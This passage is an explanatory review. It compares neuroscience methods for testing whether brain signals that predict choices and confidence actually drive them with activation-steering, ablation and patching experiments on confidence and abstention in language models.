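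Varying the dose helps to show whether an experiment silenced enough tissue. In the monkey with engineered receptors, Jeurissen and colleagues found that more clozapine produced a stronger bias, which makes the effect hard to dismiss as chance. Katz and colleagues used between 40 and 80 micrograms of muscimol and found no relation between the dose and the size of any effect. They took this as a sign that even their smaller doses had the maximum effect. But in the motion task, they would also have found no relation if every dose had been too small to have an effect. Jeurissen and colleagues typically used 160 micrograms of muscimol, twice the largest dose in the earlier experiment.

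A null result is also more convincing when silencing other areas with the same method affects performance in the same task. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, researchers used light to briefly silence different parts of mouse cortex during a visual decision. Silencing visual cortex impaired performance around the time the stimulus appeared, and silencing the secondary motor cortex did so slightly later. Silencing the primary motor cortex had no significant effect at any time. The brief pulses left little time for compensation, although they do not rule out redundancy.

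These requirements would make it hard to test whether monkeys use LIP to judge their confidence. In the usual task, the sure bet is available on only half of the trials, so a monkey decides whether to opt out on about 50 of the first 100 trials in a session. Suppose silencing LIP raised opting out from 45% to 49%, as the strong current did in the MT experiment. Experimenters would need about 2,400 such decisions with LIP silenced, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That would take nearly 50 drug sessions if they used only early trials. Having the monkeys bet on every trial, as Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch did, would halve the number of sessions for an effect of the same size.

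## How can a signal predict choices without driving them?

A neuron can predict an animal's choices without influencing them if it shares noise with neurons that do influence them, or if it receives feedback from a decision made elsewhere. It can also do so if something else, such as a recent reward, affects both its activity and the choice. Any of these could explain why LIP activity predicts choices so well even though monkeys can judge motion almost normally when most of that activity is silenced.

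### Shared noise, feedback and common causes

Neurons share noise when they receive input from the same cells. Suppose a random burst of activity in early visual cortex reaches two groups of neurons that prefer rightward motion, and only one group drives the choice. Both groups will fire more on trials where the monkey chooses right. Noise can also come from changes in excitability that scale many neurons' responses together. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021) reanalysed classic recordings from MT in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* and found that such changes accounted for an average of 62% of the trial-to-trial variability in a neuron's firing.

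With feedback, the decision influences the neuron. This can make the neuron appear to respond to the stimulus. A trained monkey usually chooses right when the dots move right, so a neuron that receives only a choice signal, and fires more for rightward choices, will also fire more for rightward motion. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* describes this kind of confusion between stimulus and choice signals in recordings from VIP and MSTd, made while monkeys judged which way they themselves were moving.

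Something that happens before the stimulus appears can affect both the signal and the choice. A monkey that just got no reward for answering left may lean towards right on the next trial, and the missed reward may also change activity in its visual cortex. Planning an eye movement to the right could both change a neuron's firing and make the monkey more likely to answer right.

### A neuron the brain ignores

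Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, worked out how choice probability depends on shared noise and on how the brain uses each neuron. In the standard model, the decision variable is a weighted sum of firing rates,

*d* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

where *r* is a neuron's firing rate and *w* is its readout weight. A neuron with a weight of zero has no influence on the choice.

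Let ξ be the correlation between a neuron's firing and *d* over many trials with the same stimulus. If both vary normally and the animal makes each choice equally often, then

choice probability = 1/2 + (2/π) × arctan(ξ / √(2 − ξ²))

The formula gives a choice probability of 0.5 when the correlation ξ is 0 and 1 when ξ is 1. For weak correlations, this is close to 0.5 + 0.45ξ. Chicharro and colleagues extended the formula to cases where the animal makes one choice more often than the other. If it makes one choice 90% of the time, a weak correlation gives a choice probability about 22% further from 0.5 than it would if both choices were equally frequent. They also showed that the relation holds whether the neuron influences the decision or the decision influences the neuron, so the formula cannot distinguish the two.

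In the formula, the neuron's own weight affects its choice probability only through ξ. Suppose the brain adds up the responses of 100 neurons with equal weights, and the noise correlation between any two is 0.2. The brain ignores another neuron that has the same noise correlation with each of the 100.

| | A neuron the brain uses | The neuron it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Readout weight | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the decision variable (ξ) | 0.46 | 0.44 |
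| Choice probability | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the ignored neuron, 0.44 / √(2 − 0.44²) is 0.327. The arctangent of this is 0.316, multiplying by 2/π gives 0.20, and adding 0.5 gives a choice probability of 0.70. But removing this neuron would not change *d* on any trial, so it would not change any choice. The same is true of removing a thousand neurons like it, while removing the 100 neurons that the brain uses would remove all the brain's evidence.

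An experimenter could hardly tell the two kinds of neuron apart by their choice probabilities. Even with 1,000 trials, the standard error of each choice probability would be roughly 0.02, larger than the difference between them. The noise correlation in this example is fairly high, but even at 0.04, the average in MSTd, the ignored neuron would have a choice probability of 0.58.

### What recordings can show about readout weights

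If experimenters knew how the noise in every relevant neuron varied with the noise in every other, they could calculate the weights from choice probabilities. Each neuron's covariance with *d* is the sum of its covariances with all the neurons, each multiplied by that neuron's weight. This gives one equation per neuron, enough to solve for the weights up to an overall scale.

In practice, 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs, and some of the relevant neurons may be in areas nobody has recorded from. Small measurement errors also matter. Suppose two neurons have a noise correlation of 0.9 and the brain uses only one of them, so their correlations with the decision variable are 1 and 0.9. If an experimenter measures the noise correlation as 0.8, the same calculation gives the unused neuron about a quarter of the total weight.

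Different weights can also produce the same pattern of choice probabilities. In *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) simulated an unusual pattern they had seen in MSTd. They reproduced it both with a model that relied on correlated noise and with one in which the brain used some neurons more than others, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which model is right.

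Some broader properties of the readout may be easier to estimate, such as how many neurons contribute to a percept and how long the brain adds up their activity. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, propose ways to estimate both, including from recordings of only part of the population.

Experimenters can also test whether the weights are as good as they could be without measuring the noise correlations. If the brain reads its neurons optimally, each neuron should satisfy

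ξ = animal's threshold / neuron's threshold

The threshold is the smallest difference between stimuli that the animal, or an observer of that one neuron, can judge correctly 68% of the time. If a monkey can distinguish headings 2 degrees apart and an observer of the neuron can distinguish headings 10 degrees apart, ξ should be 0.2 and the choice probability 0.59. More informative neurons should predict choices better.

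Pitkow and colleagues (2015), in *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, found that neurons in MSTd and in several deeper structures that process balance were consistent with nearly optimal readout, but VIP neurons were not. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues later found that VIP neurons' correlations with choice were 2.0 to 2.4 times as large as optimal readout predicts, while those of MSTd neurons did not differ significantly from the prediction.

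A neuron can pass this test even if the brain does not use it. Suppose a neuron receives only a copy of the decision, mixed with unrelated noise. The noise weakens the neuron's relation to the stimulus and its relation to the choice by the same proportion, so the neuron still satisfies the equation. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues use this to argue that simple feedback cannot explain the excess in VIP. It also makes the agreement in MSTd, by itself, weaker evidence that the brain uses MSTd, although silencing MSTd does impair performance.

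Pitkow and colleagues also ask why single neurons predict behaviour at all. If the brain averaged thousands of neurons with independent noise, each would contribute so little that its link with the choice would be almost undetectable. They conclude that something severely restricts the information behind the choice. The brain may weight neurons poorly by ignoring their correlations, or the neurons may share noise that looks identical to a change in the stimulus. For example, if noise in the inner ear mimics a turn to the right, every neuron that depends on this input will respond as it would to a real turn, and averaging more of them will not remove the error.

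This second kind of noise makes the weights especially hard to recover because the neurons carry much of the same information, so many different sets of weights work almost equally well. Even if the animal's accuracy is close to the best possible and every neuron passes the optimality test, these results don't show which neurons the brain relies on.

### Choice signals that survive without spikes

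Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, separated some of these influences by recording local field potentials, small voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of many neurons, including the currents that incoming signals produce. These potentials persist when muscimol silences the neurons, because signals from elsewhere still reach them.

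The researchers reanalysed 14 sessions from four monkeys. Two monkeys had judged the direction of moving dots while electrodes recorded from MT. The other two had judged whether a pattern was circular or radial while electrodes recorded from V4, an area that helps to process shape. Each session included trials before and after a muscimol injection. The drug eliminated local spiking and made the monkeys less sensitive to the stimuli, so both areas matter for these tasks. The field response remained, but with 76% less power.

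Hou and colleagues split the field potentials into frequency bands and calculated choice probability from the power in each band between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. They matched the difficulty of the trials so that the monkeys performed equally well before and after the injection.

| Frequency band | Choice probability before silencing | After silencing |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
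| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The high-gamma signal fell to chance, while the low-gamma signal barely changed and remained significantly above chance. All these values are close to 0.5. By the formula, a value of 0.521 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 with the decision variable.

The surviving low-gamma signal cannot reflect local spikes influencing the choice, because the local neurons had stopped firing. A neuron that does not fire sends almost nothing to other areas, however much input it receives. The signal probably reflects input from neurons that were still active. A field potential can also pick up activity from some distance away, so part of the signal might come from neighbouring tissue that the drug did not reach.

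The source of that input could still drive the choice. Hou and colleagues suggest that the silenced neurons may share noise with other visual areas, such as MST for motion, whose signals inform the decision. The input would then be a copy of evidence that reaches the decision by another path. It could also be feedback from a decision circuit, but even feedback may influence behaviour by helping the circuit settle on one option. To test whether the source drives the choice, experimenters would have to identify it and silence it too.

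High-gamma power closely follows local spiking, so it should lose its relation to choice when spiking stops, whether the spikes had been driving the decision or responding to feedback from it. This makes the loss of the high-gamma signal hard to interpret, though Hou and colleagues consider it consistent with sensory signals flowing forward to the decision. The drop in the monkeys' performance is better evidence that the spikes mattered.

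They also report that a decoder could identify the stimulus from high-gamma activity about as well after silencing as before, which suggests that a loss of the stimulus signal does not explain why the choice signal disappeared. The evidence is convincing for V4, where accuracy went from 62.6% to 61.6%. In MT, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 51.9%, most of the way to chance, and the study may have had too few sessions for the drop to reach significance.

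Activity between 5 and 30 Hz was related to recent rewards. Before the stimulus appeared, choice probability in this band was higher after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one in three of the four monkeys (0.524 versus 0.485 in one of them). With local spiking silenced, all four monkeys showed the difference. A common cause would produce this pattern. The researchers suggested that missing a reward affects both activity and choices by making the monkey more alert, but they found no evidence for this.

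Timing could not separate the influence of sensory signals from that of feedback. Neuroscientists often assume that sensory signals predict choices early in a trial and feedback predicts them later. Before silencing, the signals emerged on average at 101 milliseconds in the highest frequency band, 110 in the middle band and 116 in the lowest, and none of these differences was statistically reliable.

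### The same problem with decoded confidence

The formula also gives a rough idea of how well a neuron could predict opting out even if the circuit that decides whether to bet doesn't use it. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys opted out on nearly half of the trials that offered the bet, close to the equal split that the formula assumes. Suppose a monkey opts out whenever its internal estimate of being right falls below a criterion, and the neuron's firing has a correlation of 0.44 with that estimate. If we compare a random trial on which the monkey declined the bet with one on which it opted out, the neuron will fire more on the first about 70% of the time.

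Shared noise is a likely source of such a correlation, because LIP and any separate confidence circuit would both depend on evidence from MT. Replaying identical dots, as Kiani and Shadlen did, rules out differences in the stimulus but not noise that arises in MT and travels to both places. With such noise, activity in every area that receives the evidence should predict the bet.

Feedback could also reach LIP from a circuit that has already assessed the decision. Kiani and Shadlen's recordings from neurons that covered the sure-bet target are evidence against feedback from an early plan to look at that target, but not against feedback about confidence itself. Recent rewards could also affect both LIP activity and choices. For example, a monkey may be more cautious after a time-out, and its LIP activity may also be different. Experimenters can check for this by comparing trials with the same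 recent history.

A decoder's weights do not reveal the brain's weights either. In the example with 100 neurons, a decoder given only the ignored neuron would assign it a large weight, because it predicts the choice. The decoder would learn to disregard that neuron if it were also given the other 100. Zylberberg and Shadlen's decoder used at most a couple of hundred LIP neurons, so its weights could reflect neurons elsewhere that they did not record.

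Stimulating MT avoids this problem because the experimenters switched the current on during randomly chosen trials. Past rewards, feedback and shared noise could not have determined which trials received it, so the current must have caused the shift in bets.

### Combining decoding with behaviour and intervention

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, propose looking for what they call intersection information, the information about the stimulus that the animal uses to make its choice. A neural signal can predict both the stimulus and the choice without carrying any intersection information.

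In one example, two neurons both fire earlier when an animal sees green than when it sees blue. An observer who knows when the stimulus appeared can identify the colour by adding the times of the neurons' first spikes. But the animal can't tell when the stimulus appeared, so its brain can use only the difference between the two times. This difference determines the choice but is unrelated to the colour. Recordings from the two neurons would predict both the colour and the choice, even though the animal would identify the colour correctly only by chance.

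To detect this, Panzeri and colleagues count the trials on which the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also answers correctly. If the decoder is right on 80% of trials and the animal on 75%, they should be right together on 60% if their successes are unrelated. If they are right together on 70%, the animal tends to succeed when the neural signal is accurate, as expected if it uses the signal.

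That result could still arise because the recorded signal shares noise with an unrecorded one that drives the choice. To test this, experimenters impose many patterns of activity, which breaks the activity's usual correlation with other neurons. They note which choice each pattern produces and check whether it matches the stimulus decoded from that pattern. Because some artificial patterns rarely occur naturally, Panzeri and colleagues recommend giving more weight to those that are common during normal perception.

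In an experiment with similar logic, mice used their whiskers to locate a pole. Both the number of spikes in touch-sensitive cortex and their timing predicted where the pole was and what the mouse would do. When researchers used light to make neurons there fire as the whiskers moved, the mice responded as if they had touched a pole that wasn't there. Adding information to the timing of the spikes did not make this illusion any stronger. The mice therefore seemed to use the number of spikes but not their timing, even though both predicted their choices.

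Recording and silencing can also be combined to test how the brain weights whole areas. If the brain relies too heavily on the noisier VIP, as in the earlier example, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues predict that partly silencing VIP would improve performance by bringing VIP's weight closer to the best value. They also predict that silencing VIP would roughly double the correlations between MSTd neurons and choice. If the brain mostly ignores VIP, they expect no improvement and about the same correlations. They think this is more likely, because relying too heavily on VIP would require the brain to waste nearly all the information its neurons carry.

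A similar approach could test whether monkeys use the confidence signal in LIP. The monkey would need to make a choice and a bet on every trial, as in Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's experiment. Experimenters would first look at the decoder's mistakes. If the monkey uses the signal, then among correct choices about the same stimulus, it should bet low more often when the decoder wrongly predicts an error.

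Experimenters would then try to change the decoded confidence without changing the decoded choice. This may be possible because the two decoders weight LIP neurons differently. A current that excites every neuron near an electrode would be too crude, so experimenters would need to control selected neurons individually, for instance with light. If the monkey bet high more often when the decoded confidence was raised, while its choices stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it uses the signal. If the bets did not change, LIP might only receive a copy of the signal, or other areas might supply enough of the same information to outweigh the change.

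## Do language models use the confidence signals that can be read from them?

When researchers alter the internal activity that tracks confidence in language models, the models decline more or fewer questions, report higher or lower confidence, and spend more or less time rechecking their answers. It is harder to show that this activity is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, because in some of these experiments it could equally be a readiness to commit to an answer. Similarly, it is hard to tell low confidence from caution in the pulvinar experiment.

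### Where a language model's activity sits

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For each token it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, 62 of them in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each layer adds something to the vector and can use the vectors of earlier tokens, but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

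Researchers can record a language model's activation vector at any token and layer, and fit a decoder to it much as they would to the spike counts of LIP neurons. They can also change the vector while the model runs.

| Intervention | What researchers do | Nearest brain experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Add a chosen vector to the activity | Stimulating MT, which added evidence for one direction |
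| Ablation | Replace the activity with an average from many runs | Silencing the pulvinar or LIP with muscimol |
| Activation patching | Copy the activity from one run into another | No close match; using light to impose chosen patterns on touch neurons in mice comes nearest |

Researchers usually build a steering vector by averaging the model's activity over one set of runs, such as confident ones, and subtracting the average over another set, such as doubtful ones. Anything else that differs between the two sets also ends up in the vector.

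### An opt-out task for language models

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, borrowed the opt-out design from animal research. They gave models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. In the first round, the model had to choose an answer. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave that answer, rescaled so that its probabilities matched its accuracy on other questions. In the second round, a fifth option let the model abstain.

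In a first round, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. These questions vary in difficulty, unlike Kiani and Shadlen's identical dot displays, so a model could raise its accuracy just by declining the hard ones. The researchers therefore measured each question's difficulty by GPT-4o's average accuracy over 20 attempts, with the options in different orders. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than difficulty did, and difficulty added little once the statistical model included confidence.

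Abstaining differed somewhat from taking a sure bet, because the task had no rewards. The prompt told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct answer, and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model could therefore choose 5 because it judged all four options wrong, rather than because it was unsure which was right.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions they had not used to build the vector. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt, steering one layer at a time. The effects below are averages over layers 30 to 40.

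| | Strongest steering towards low confidence | Strongest steering towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions, so the vector worked in both directions.

The accuracy figures suggest that steering did little damage to the answers. Gemma got 55.1% right in the first round, when it had to answer every question, and 53.7% of its answers were right when steering made it answer 93% of the questions. At the other extreme, it answered only 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Between the two extremes, its correct answers rose from about 20% of all questions to about 50%. If it kept the answers it was already giving, about 51% of the additional ones were right. That is somewhat lower than 59.2%, as we would expect if the model first gives up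 the answers it is least sure of.

Accuracy could stay similar even if the answers changed, because some could go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Just adding the fifth option changed which of the four original options Gemma ranked highest 22.5% of the time, even on the questions it went on to answer. The experiment therefore shows a large change in abstention and a small change in accuracy, but it doesn't hold the answers fixed.

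The researchers also varied the criterion for abstaining without altering the network. They told four models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. This is similar to changing the size of the sure reward for a monkey. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first round still helped predict which questions they would decline. However, the models did not follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, rather than 80%.

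### Did steering change confidence or push the model to abstain?

Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, to compare two ways steering might work. Steering might move probability from abstaining to the four answers, which they treated as a change in confidence. It might also change the policy, meaning how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26% to the change in policy. These shares are approximate because effects in this kind of model do not add up exactly.

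The way they built the steering vector makes this result hard to interpret. They ranked the questions by a margin,

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

and subtracted the average activity on 25 low-margin questions from the average on 25 high-margin ones. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector does not just separate right answers from wrong ones. But the two groups also differed in how close the model came to abstaining.

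| | High-margin questions | Low-margin questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best answer | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Probability of abstaining | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.52 | 0.02 |

About 30% of the difference in margin comes from the probability of abstaining. Because the researchers recorded the activity just before the model produced its answer, part of the vector may directly make the model more or less likely to output the number 5. Similarly, stimulating neurons that plan a monkey's eye movement to the sure-bet target would make the monkey opt out more, but we would not conclude that it had become less sure about the dots.

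The mediation analysis can't rule this out, because it measures confidence with the same margin. Gemma always gave its most probable response in these runs, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative, meaning that abstaining was more probable than every answer. Anything that makes the model abstain must therefore lower the margin, whether or not it affects how the model rates the four answers.

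Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.37, the other three answers share 0.38, and abstaining has 0.25. If steering triples the weight on abstaining and leaves the other weights unchanged, rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 raises abstaining to 0.50 and lowers the best answer to about 0.25. The analysis would count this as a loss of confidence, even though the best answer's share of the probability given to the four answers is still 49%. A better measure would use only the relative probabilities of the four answers. The researchers did this when they compared the first two rounds, but not in the mediation analysis.

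The paper replies that researchers should take a steering vector from the same setting in which they apply it. On this view, only the round with an abstention option contains the confidence signal in the form that guides the decision. This is a reasonable way to find a vector that works, but it does not separate confidence from a tendency to abstain.

Another finding makes the concern more serious. The researchers recorded activity at the same point in the prompt during the first round, when the model could not abstain. This activity predicted which questions the model later declined, even after they accounted for both the probability-based confidence and the confidence the model reported in words (area under the curve 0.77). They do not know whether this extra information is a part of confidence that neither measure captures or something else that makes the model abstain.

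### A vector taken before any mention of abstaining

A follow-up paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids part of this problem. Kumaran first had models answer questions and rate their confidence, without telling them they could later abstain. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, he extracted a direction related to stated confidence from the activity just after the answer, and steering along it changed how often the model later abstained. The model had already given its answer, so steering could change only the decision to commit to it. The prompt had not yet mentioned abstaining when the direction was extracted, so the direction could not have picked up a direct push towards that option from the prompt.

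The rest of the paper casts doubt on whether this direction represents confidence in the sense of an estimated probability of being correct. Across eight models, including four that reason at length before answering, stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness, with an average difference of 0.16 in the area under the curve. In Gemma 4, a decoder using activity just after the answer predicted later abstention with an area of 0.94, but correctness with an area of only about 0.66.

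A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of being right. If a model abstains whenever its estimate falls below a threshold, the estimate will predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly. To check whether this explained the gap, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence predictable from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median area 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49).

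He concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. His conclusion depends on how well the option probabilities measure the evidence for an answer, which they do less well in models that reason before answering. If he is right, the steering experiment shows that a signal behind stated confidence influences abstention, but that signal may be closer to a criterion for committing to an answer than to an estimate of accuracy.

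### Altering stated confidence while the answer stays fixed

Kumaran steered at the position just after the answer because earlier experiments had shown that this position matters for stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer, using ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because the answer was already in the prompt, their interventions could change the model's confidence in the answer but not the answer itself.

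They altered the activity at the line break between the answer and the request for a rating. A token cannot draw on later text, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed before the model reached the request. The researchers tried four interventions there:

- **Steering:** They built a vector from 25 answers the model had called "Almost certain" and 25 it had given "No chance", all of them in fact correct. Adding the vector raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25.
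- **Ablation:** Replacing the activity with an average over confident and doubtful runs partly disrupted the ratings.
- **Patching:** They first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with averages, which made the model give its lowest rating. Restoring the original activity at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence.
- **Swapping:** They replaced the activity with activity from a different question and answer.

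A swap could change the rating simply because the activity comes from a different question. To test for this, the researchers swapped activity into the same 400 confident runs from either another confident run or a doubtful one. If the swap only disrupted the model, both sources should have similar effects. Confidence fell further when the activity came from a doubtful run. In the reverse test, activity from confident runs raised the ratings of doubtful runs more than activity from other doubtful runs did. The researchers also matched the runs for question and answer length.

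These controls show that the line break carries something that moves ratings in a particular direction from one question to another, but they don't show exactly what it is. Doubtful runs might also share other features, such as an obscure topic, which the swap would transfer too.

Interventions at the very next token had no effect on confidence, even though a decoder could read both confidence and correctness from that token. The network does not seem to use this information at that location. The result was similar at the last token before the answer. A decoder could read some information about stated confidence there, but steering, patching and ablation did not change the rating.

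The researchers also checked whether the altered activity was unlike anything the model normally produces. They compared the altered vectors with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The similarity at the line break was between 0.998 and 1 for 90% of pairs of ordinary runs.

| Intervention at the line break | Similarity to the original activity | Within the ordinary range? |
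|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.999 | Yes |
| Weaker steering | 0.999 | Yes |
| Stronger steering, towards high confidence | 0.992 | No |
| Stronger steering, towards low confidence | 0.994 | No |

The stronger steering went outside the natural range, although the paper describes all of its interventions as staying within it. That steering turned the activity by about 7.3 degrees (a similarity of 0.992), roughly twice the 3.6 degrees (0.998) at the edge of the range. Steering the next token by a similar amount did not affect confidence, which is better evidence than the range itself that the results did not come from general disruption.

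The check is also fairly lenient. If activity on unrelated questions usually differs by less than 4 degrees, a few degrees are enough to distinguish one question from another. An altered vector can therefore be close to the original and still point in a direction the model never produces. Swaps are safer in this respect because the inserted activity comes from a real run.

The model's stated confidence reflected more than the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38%.

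The results for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, resemble those for LIP. Patching and swapping activity after the answer changed the model's stated confidence, but ablating it had no effect beyond the control. A decoder could also read confidence from the reasoning text, especially near its end, so the model probably had other sources for it. In the terms used for brain areas, the signal after the answer was influential but not necessary. Even in Gemma, blocking the direct path from the line break to the point where the model gives its rating had an effect only with a very short prompt. With a longer prompt, the information could probably travel through the tokens in between.

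### An accuracy signal that stated confidence leaves out

Some models' internal activity seems to contain a better estimate of their accuracy than their stated confidence does. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's accuracy on each question by asking it 50 times. In Qwen2.5-7B, a decoder predicted this accuracy well from activity recorded before the model began to answer (r = 0.80). The direction in the activity that best predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted stated confidence. A model's stated confidence could therefore change a great deal without any change in the decoded estimate of accuracy.

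They then steered the models along a direction for stated confidence. In one condition, the model rated its chance of solving a problem but did not attempt it, so steering could change only its confidence. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% when steered in one direction and 86% when steered in the other. When the models solved the problem and rated themselves in the same response, stronger steering also made their answers less accurate. Experiments that steer a model while it is still working on an answer may therefore change its accuracy as well as its confidence.

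Because of how this vector was built, it may represent an instruction to write high or low numbers rather than the model's own assessment. To get a wide range of ratings, the researchers added notes to the prompt that told the model how confident to be, such as one telling it to give most problems a confidence below 20. They built the vector by comparing high and low ratings of the same question, which removes differences in difficulty and topic but not the difference in notes.

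Miao and Ungar also corrected the ratings by steering the model on each question until its stated confidence was close to the accuracy predicted by the decoder. On maths problems, this reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

The improvement shows that the accuracy signal could produce much better ratings and that the models were not fully using it. It does not show that they can use it by themselves, since the decoder supplied the estimate and steering only made the model state it, so printing the decoder's output would have worked about as well. The models might still use the accuracy signal for something other than stated confidence, but testing this would require altering the signal directly.

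### Does a change in confidence carry over to other behaviour?

If a model has a general confidence signal, changing it should affect several kinds of behaviour. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested this using features, patterns of activity inside the model, that the researchers had linked to expressions of uncertainty such as "might" and "could". Strengthening the 20 features most closely linked to uncertainty made the model switch to "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases where it had wrongly committed to an answer. But the same change hardly affected numerical ratings. Of 241 errors with too high a rating, only one had its rating fall below 5.

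The features therefore affected whether the model gave an answer, but not the confidence score it reported. The researchers strengthened the features only when the model was wrong, so the switch to "I don't know" does not show whether the features help the model identify its mistakes or make it abstain more often in general.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found a wider effect in three 32-billion-parameter models that reason at length. These models often reach an answer, then write a word such as "Wait" and go back to check it. In about 87% of runs, every answer they proposed was the same, and runs contained about eight proposals on average.

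The researchers paused the models after each proposal and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. They built one steering vector from high and low ratings. For comparison, they built another from the difference between final proposals, after which the model stopped, and earlier ones. They then measured how much each vector could change the chance of backtracking and the stated confidence. The table gives the difference between steering in the two directions.

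| Model | Backtracking: confidence vector | Backtracking: commitment vector | Rating: confidence vector | Rating: commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 59 points | 56 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 65 points | 64 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 74 points | 81 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence vector changed backtracking about as much as the commitment vector, which was built for that purpose. The ratings did not cover whether the model would continue, so it is harder to argue that the researchers simply built this behaviour into the confidence vector. The commitment vector had much less effect on the ratings. The confidence vector therefore seems to contain more than a readiness to stop, which is some evidence that stated confidence is not purely commitment.

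The effect lasted beyond the next word. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering the models towards high confidence from the middle of a run, the models made about four fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. Steering towards low confidence added nearly five proposals and about 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little in either case. Since the models rarely change their answer, steering mainly changed how long they kept checking it.

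In unaltered runs, stated confidence correlated only weakly with whether a model stopped after a proposal (0.15, where the highest possible value was about 0.59 because final proposals are much rarer than earlier ones). Stated confidence may be a poor measure of the signal that the vector changes. Steering may also move the signal further than it normally varies at these points, since the researchers recorded the activity for the vector at the end of their own question about confidence. To find out, they could measure how much the activity at ordinary proposals varies along the vector's direction, and whether that variation predicts when the model stops.

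## Are interventions on artificial networks easier to interpret than those on brains?

Researchers can change an artificial network far more precisely than a brain, and can check exactly what they changed, but the results are only somewhat easier to interpret. Most of the problems with the animal experiments also occur in networks, in a different form. One is worse in networks because researchers often use an optimiser to search for the change with the largest effect.

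### What researchers gain

The largest LIP recordings described earlier covered about 200 neurons at once. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit in every layer. They can also run the same input twice, with and without an intervention. If they turn off random sampling, an unaltered network gives the same output every time, so any difference must come from the intervention.

A researcher can alter one vector in an artificial network without directly altering anything else, whereas muscimol spreads through brain tissue and electrical current excites passing fibres. Researchers can also cut a single link in a network and leave both ends working, which would be very hard to do as cleanly in a monkey. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, blocked Gemma's access to the line break after its answer at the point where it gave its confidence rating. With a short prompt, this changed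 up to about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked a control position. Blocking access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model was not computing its confidence afresh when asked.

A network's weights also stay fixed while researchers test it. Monkeys whose LIP was silenced overcame their bias over hundreds of trials and carried some of the improvement into later sessions. A network cannot carry this kind of adjustment from one separate run to the next, although within one long response it can still react to what it has already written.

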